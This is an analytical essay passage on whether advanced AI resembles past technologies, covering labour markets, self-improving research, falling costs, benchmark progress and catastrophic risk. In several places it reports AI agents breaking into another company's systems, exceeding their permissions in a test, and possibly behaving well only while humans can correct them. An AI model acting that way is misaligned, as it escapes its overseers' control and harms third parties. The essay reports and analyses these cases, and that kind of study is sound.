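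The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI would not be continuous with past technologies just because its effects were gradual. Its original version concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, objects that the future Narayanan himself considers foreseeable includes AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions.

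This dispute is partly about the word "normal" and partly about whether there will be a sudden break with the past. In the 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" one happens, for example because AI learns to improve itself. That qualification makes the position easier to defend, but it also means the framework can't settle an argument with people who expect such a break.

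### Machines that choose their own steps

Electric motors and AI agents can both fail dangerously, but an AI agent also works out its own steps towards a goal. These may include steps its operators did not expect or want, such as looking for a way around a safety switch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The evaluation organisation METR later investigated the incident. Ding and Dafoe take the comparison between AI and electricity further than most writers, but they also name autonomy as one of the differences.

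People have long experience with helpers that have aims of their own. Horses bolt and employees steal, so owners and employers use harnesses, audits and courts. In this respect an AI agent is more like a horse or an employee than a car. But those methods depend on the supervisor being able to understand what the helper is doing, and on most helpers not misbehaving in the same way at once. Thousands of copies of one AI system can share the same fault, and they may work too fast for anyone to follow.

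Developers can also train AI to behave better. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, attacked targets outside its permission in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself and modelled it on one known incident. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that passed 1,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

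Narayanan mainly answers that people will decide how much control to hand over to AI. In the lecture, Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting but stays in control, and argues that an economy in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity, even if those systems behaved well. Companies may still hand over more control than is wise, because supervision costs money and their competitors may do without it. Narayanan accepts that preventing this will take policy and politics.

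### Machines that do most kinds of work

Leontief worried that computers would take over mental work as engines had taken over muscle work, and the blogger Kevin Drum made the same argument about AI in Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites*. If developers build AI that can do anything a human brain can, it will also be able to do any new jobs it creates, and more cheaply. Drum was exasperated that intelligent people took comfort from the Industrial Revolution, because one case can't show how every later revolution will end.

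One of Drum's readers replied that this argument assumes its own conclusion, because defining AI as better than people at everything already rules out any human advantage. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether developers will build such a system. Another reader pointed out that millions of people still do physical work two centuries after the steam engine, because a person is often cheaper than a machine that could do the job.

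So far, AI has taken over tasks much more often than whole jobs. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision. Narayanan argues that this is true of software because writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it.

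Narayanan also cites radiologists and translators. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, and the number of translators has been roughly stable. Bank tellers are a less comforting example. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. American teller jobs then fell sharply after about 2010, as customers began to bank on their phones. Similarly, railways created work for horses, and trucks later took it away. A technology that complements workers today may therefore be followed by one that replaces them.

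AI still needs supervision partly because it is unreliable. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and they are always the same ones, a company can safely give it those. But someone has to check everything if the agent might fail unpredictably on any task. Narayanan's team found that ordinary tests of agents did not distinguish these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

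Small error rates matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 20-step job without error only about 54% of the time. Agents that check their own work do better. The weakness may also be temporary, and Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving.

### AI that does AI research

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, but people still had to decide what to try. A system that could make those decisions might build a better version of itself, which could then build another. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, suggested in May that developers might soon build a system that could start this process. Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build such systems, so Clark is well informed but not neutral.

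Whether self-improvement leads to explosive progress depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, and any number of improvements would fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much work instead, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. In reality, shortages of chips or electricity would interrupt the accelerating sequence at some point.

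The best recent evidence on the speed of research comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI chooses experiments. It used eight new research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts tackled each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

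The main measure is efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3, though with so few problems the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

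Progress looks less dramatic when measured by the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used. That quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, and the pace has not increased. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the likely reason is that the problems did not require inventions, rather than that AI cannot make them.

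The problems were also better defined than most research problems, because each came with a quick and accurate way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. No model had to decide which problem was worth studying.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less tidy research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both. According to the team's summary, the agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, left more than half of their budget for AI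 use unspent, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor, who led the project, are known for doubting that explosive progress is near. The two studies are compatible. AI is now better than good researchers at improving a result it can measure quickly, but in mid-2026 it was still poor at research where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea has worked.

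Work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI does its share 100 times faster. If that share is half of the work, the project becomes only about twice as fast. It becomes about 9 times as fast if the share is 90%, and 50 times as fast if it is 99%. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all the research should therefore expect a far larger effect than someone who expects it to do most of it.

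Narayanan points out in the 2026 lecture that some of the slowest parts of progress happen outside the computer. A new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of trials, no matter how quickly someone thinks of it.

AI research has fewer such delays because most of its experiments run on computers, so it could speed up well before medicine or construction does. Second Thoughts argues that the other delays are temporary, and illustrates this with an imaginary robot industry on the asteroid Ceres that needs no permits and employs nobody. The robots double in number every year at first, and later every six months, until there are ten trillion. The story begins in 2055, so even this argument for radical change does not assume the barriers will fall quickly.

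### The pace of progress

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Roodman and Bye (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75% on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

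By one calculation, the price of AI is falling 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century before 1973. That implies that the price of electricity halved about every 15 years, while the price of AI halves in just over three months. Even the price of computing fell only a sixth as fast as the price of AI.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, gave a lower estimate of the fall, at five- to tenfold a year. It also warned that much of the progress on difficult tests came from using more expensive models, so the best available performance may not be getting cheaper. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. The cost of finished, checked work is probably falling much more slowly than the cost of an answer.

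AI abilities are also improving quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%.

The perfect score depended on the software around the model, which controls what input it gets and what notes it can keep. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* in September, when the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted for OpenAI's models but only 62.7% with the foundation's own. To make the comparison fair, the table uses the foundation's standard software throughout.

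| Date in 2026 | Best OpenAI or other leading model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The scores rose extremely fast, from almost nothing to 70% in eight months, but their meaning for ordinary work is less clear. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the September result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where success is harder to check than in a game.

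The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most detailed historical argument that rapid invention need not mean rapid change. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained economic power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them through the whole economy rather than by inventing them first. Spreading them requires many ordinary engineers, who take a long time to train.

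Ding and Dafoe's earlier work gives a military example. Before the First World War, Russia had good submarines and was a leader in electrical mines, but it had little electrical industry and few electricians. Its army went to war in 1914 with so little communications equipment and training that the Germans could listen to its marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners at Tannenberg. A few specialists were enough for submarines, but electrifying an army required skills and supplies from across the economy.

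Ding and Dafoe criticise military planners for confusing rapid progress in a field with rapid adoption. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But Ding and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT existed, and AI has since reached users much faster than electricity did. AI can also supply some of the skills that Russia lacked, although it can't supply the factories.

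Slow adoption gives workers and companies more time to adjust, but it protects much less against misuse or loss of control. One group with a dangerous AI system could cause great harm even if most hospitals and factories had barely started using AI.

### Learning from accidents

Societies made electricity and cars safer largely by trial and error. In 1894, American insurers worried about electrical fires backed a laboratory in Chicago to test equipment, which became Underwriters Laboratories. A national wiring code followed in 1897. Cars killed far more people, but investigators could study each crash, and engineers and governments gradually changed the vehicles, the roads and the rules.

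Learning from accidents depends on each accident being small compared with the society that learns from it. It would fail if the first serious accident were a pandemic someone had designed with AI, or an AI system nobody could shut down. Safety measures would then have to work before anyone had seen the failure they were meant to prevent.

People have had to judge the risk of a catastrophe before they could test for it at least once before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it could not. They were right, because they understood the relevant physics well. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Researchers have no theory of AI behaviour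 as reliable as the physics behind that mistaken prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "resilience", meaning measures that limit the damage whatever goes wrong. They fear that drastic restrictions, such as limiting powerful AI to a few companies, would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also doubt that people can predict the harms well enough to restrict them in advance. In a 2025 guide to their essay, they point out that AI had not disrupted elections, though many people had predicted it would, and that few had expected chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions.

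Serious accidents often follow smaller ones, so trial and error may still work for much of AI's development. OpenAI's test after the July break-in is an example, since the company learned from a failure that did limited damage. But small failures help only if people act on them and the large failure would resemble them. Oil and car companies kept selling leaded petrol for decades after it killed workers. An AI system might also behave well while people can correct it and differently once they cannot, in which case earlier tests would give no warning.

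### What survival so far can show

Optimists often point out that humanity has come through every technological change so far. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those changes are comparable to advanced AI. McKenna's opinion piece lists about fifteen advances, but Drum counts only one real precedent, the Industrial Revolution.

In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence: A Historical Perspective" (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, from revolutionary technologies, which help to bring about a fundamentally different way of life, as domesticated crops and the steam engine did. General-purpose technologies are fairly common in modern history, but revolutionary ones are much rarer. Garfinkel thinks AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology and might also be a revolutionary one, in which case it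 has only about two precedents.

The table shows how likely humanity would be to survive every change if each carried the same risk of extinction.

| Risk in each change | Chance of surviving 2 changes | Chance of surviving 15 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 86% |
| 5% | 90% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% | 4% |

Surviving fifteen changes would be good evidence against a risk of 20% in each, but it would not rule out a risk of 5%. Surviving two would be hardly any evidence against either figure. The calculation also assumes that AI carries the same risk as the earlier changes, which is what is in dispute.

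Survivorship bias may weaken the evidence further. Nobody would be alive to record a change that killed everyone, so people looking back will always find that humanity survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that could wipe them out.

Philosophers disagree about how much this bias weakens the evidence from our survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that earlier technologies were safe. The small number of precedents is a problem on either view.

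Disasters that left survivors are better evidence because people could record them. They show that technological change has sometimes been catastrophic. After 1492, European ships carried diseases to the Americas that killed most of the people there, perhaps a tenth of humanity by one estimate. Saying only that humanity survived this period leaves out those deaths.

Some people argue from the long history of economic growth that another great acceleration seems due. Second Thoughts shows world output over two thousand years and points out that growth itself has sped up. Garfinkel's "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020) found this argument weak. Figures for the distant past are largely guesswork, and they fit a sudden jump around the Industrial Revolution about as well as a steady acceleration. World growth also has not sped up since the 1960s. If growth changes through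 rare jumps, past jumps show that another is possible but do not help predict when it will come.

### What carries over from each case

The historical cases are more useful for particular mechanisms than as complete models of what AI will do.

| Historical case | What carries over to advanced AI | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light | One better component can remove a limit that experts think is permanent | Rival industries had decades to adapt |
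| Electric motors | The largest gains come after organisations change how they work | Only people could plan and carry out the changes |
| Horse manure | Present faults are a poor guide to future ones | The harm built up slowly, in plain sight, and cities could reverse it |
| Motor car | Side effects depend on how people change their behaviour | Each accident was small enough to learn from |
| Horses | Workers lose their jobs when a machine does the same work for less than their upkeep | Horses could not vote or own the machines |
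| Radio and television | Early uses are a poor guide to later ones | People made all the programmes |
| Stage performers | One performance or system can serve the customers of thousands of workers | The highest rewards went to human stars |
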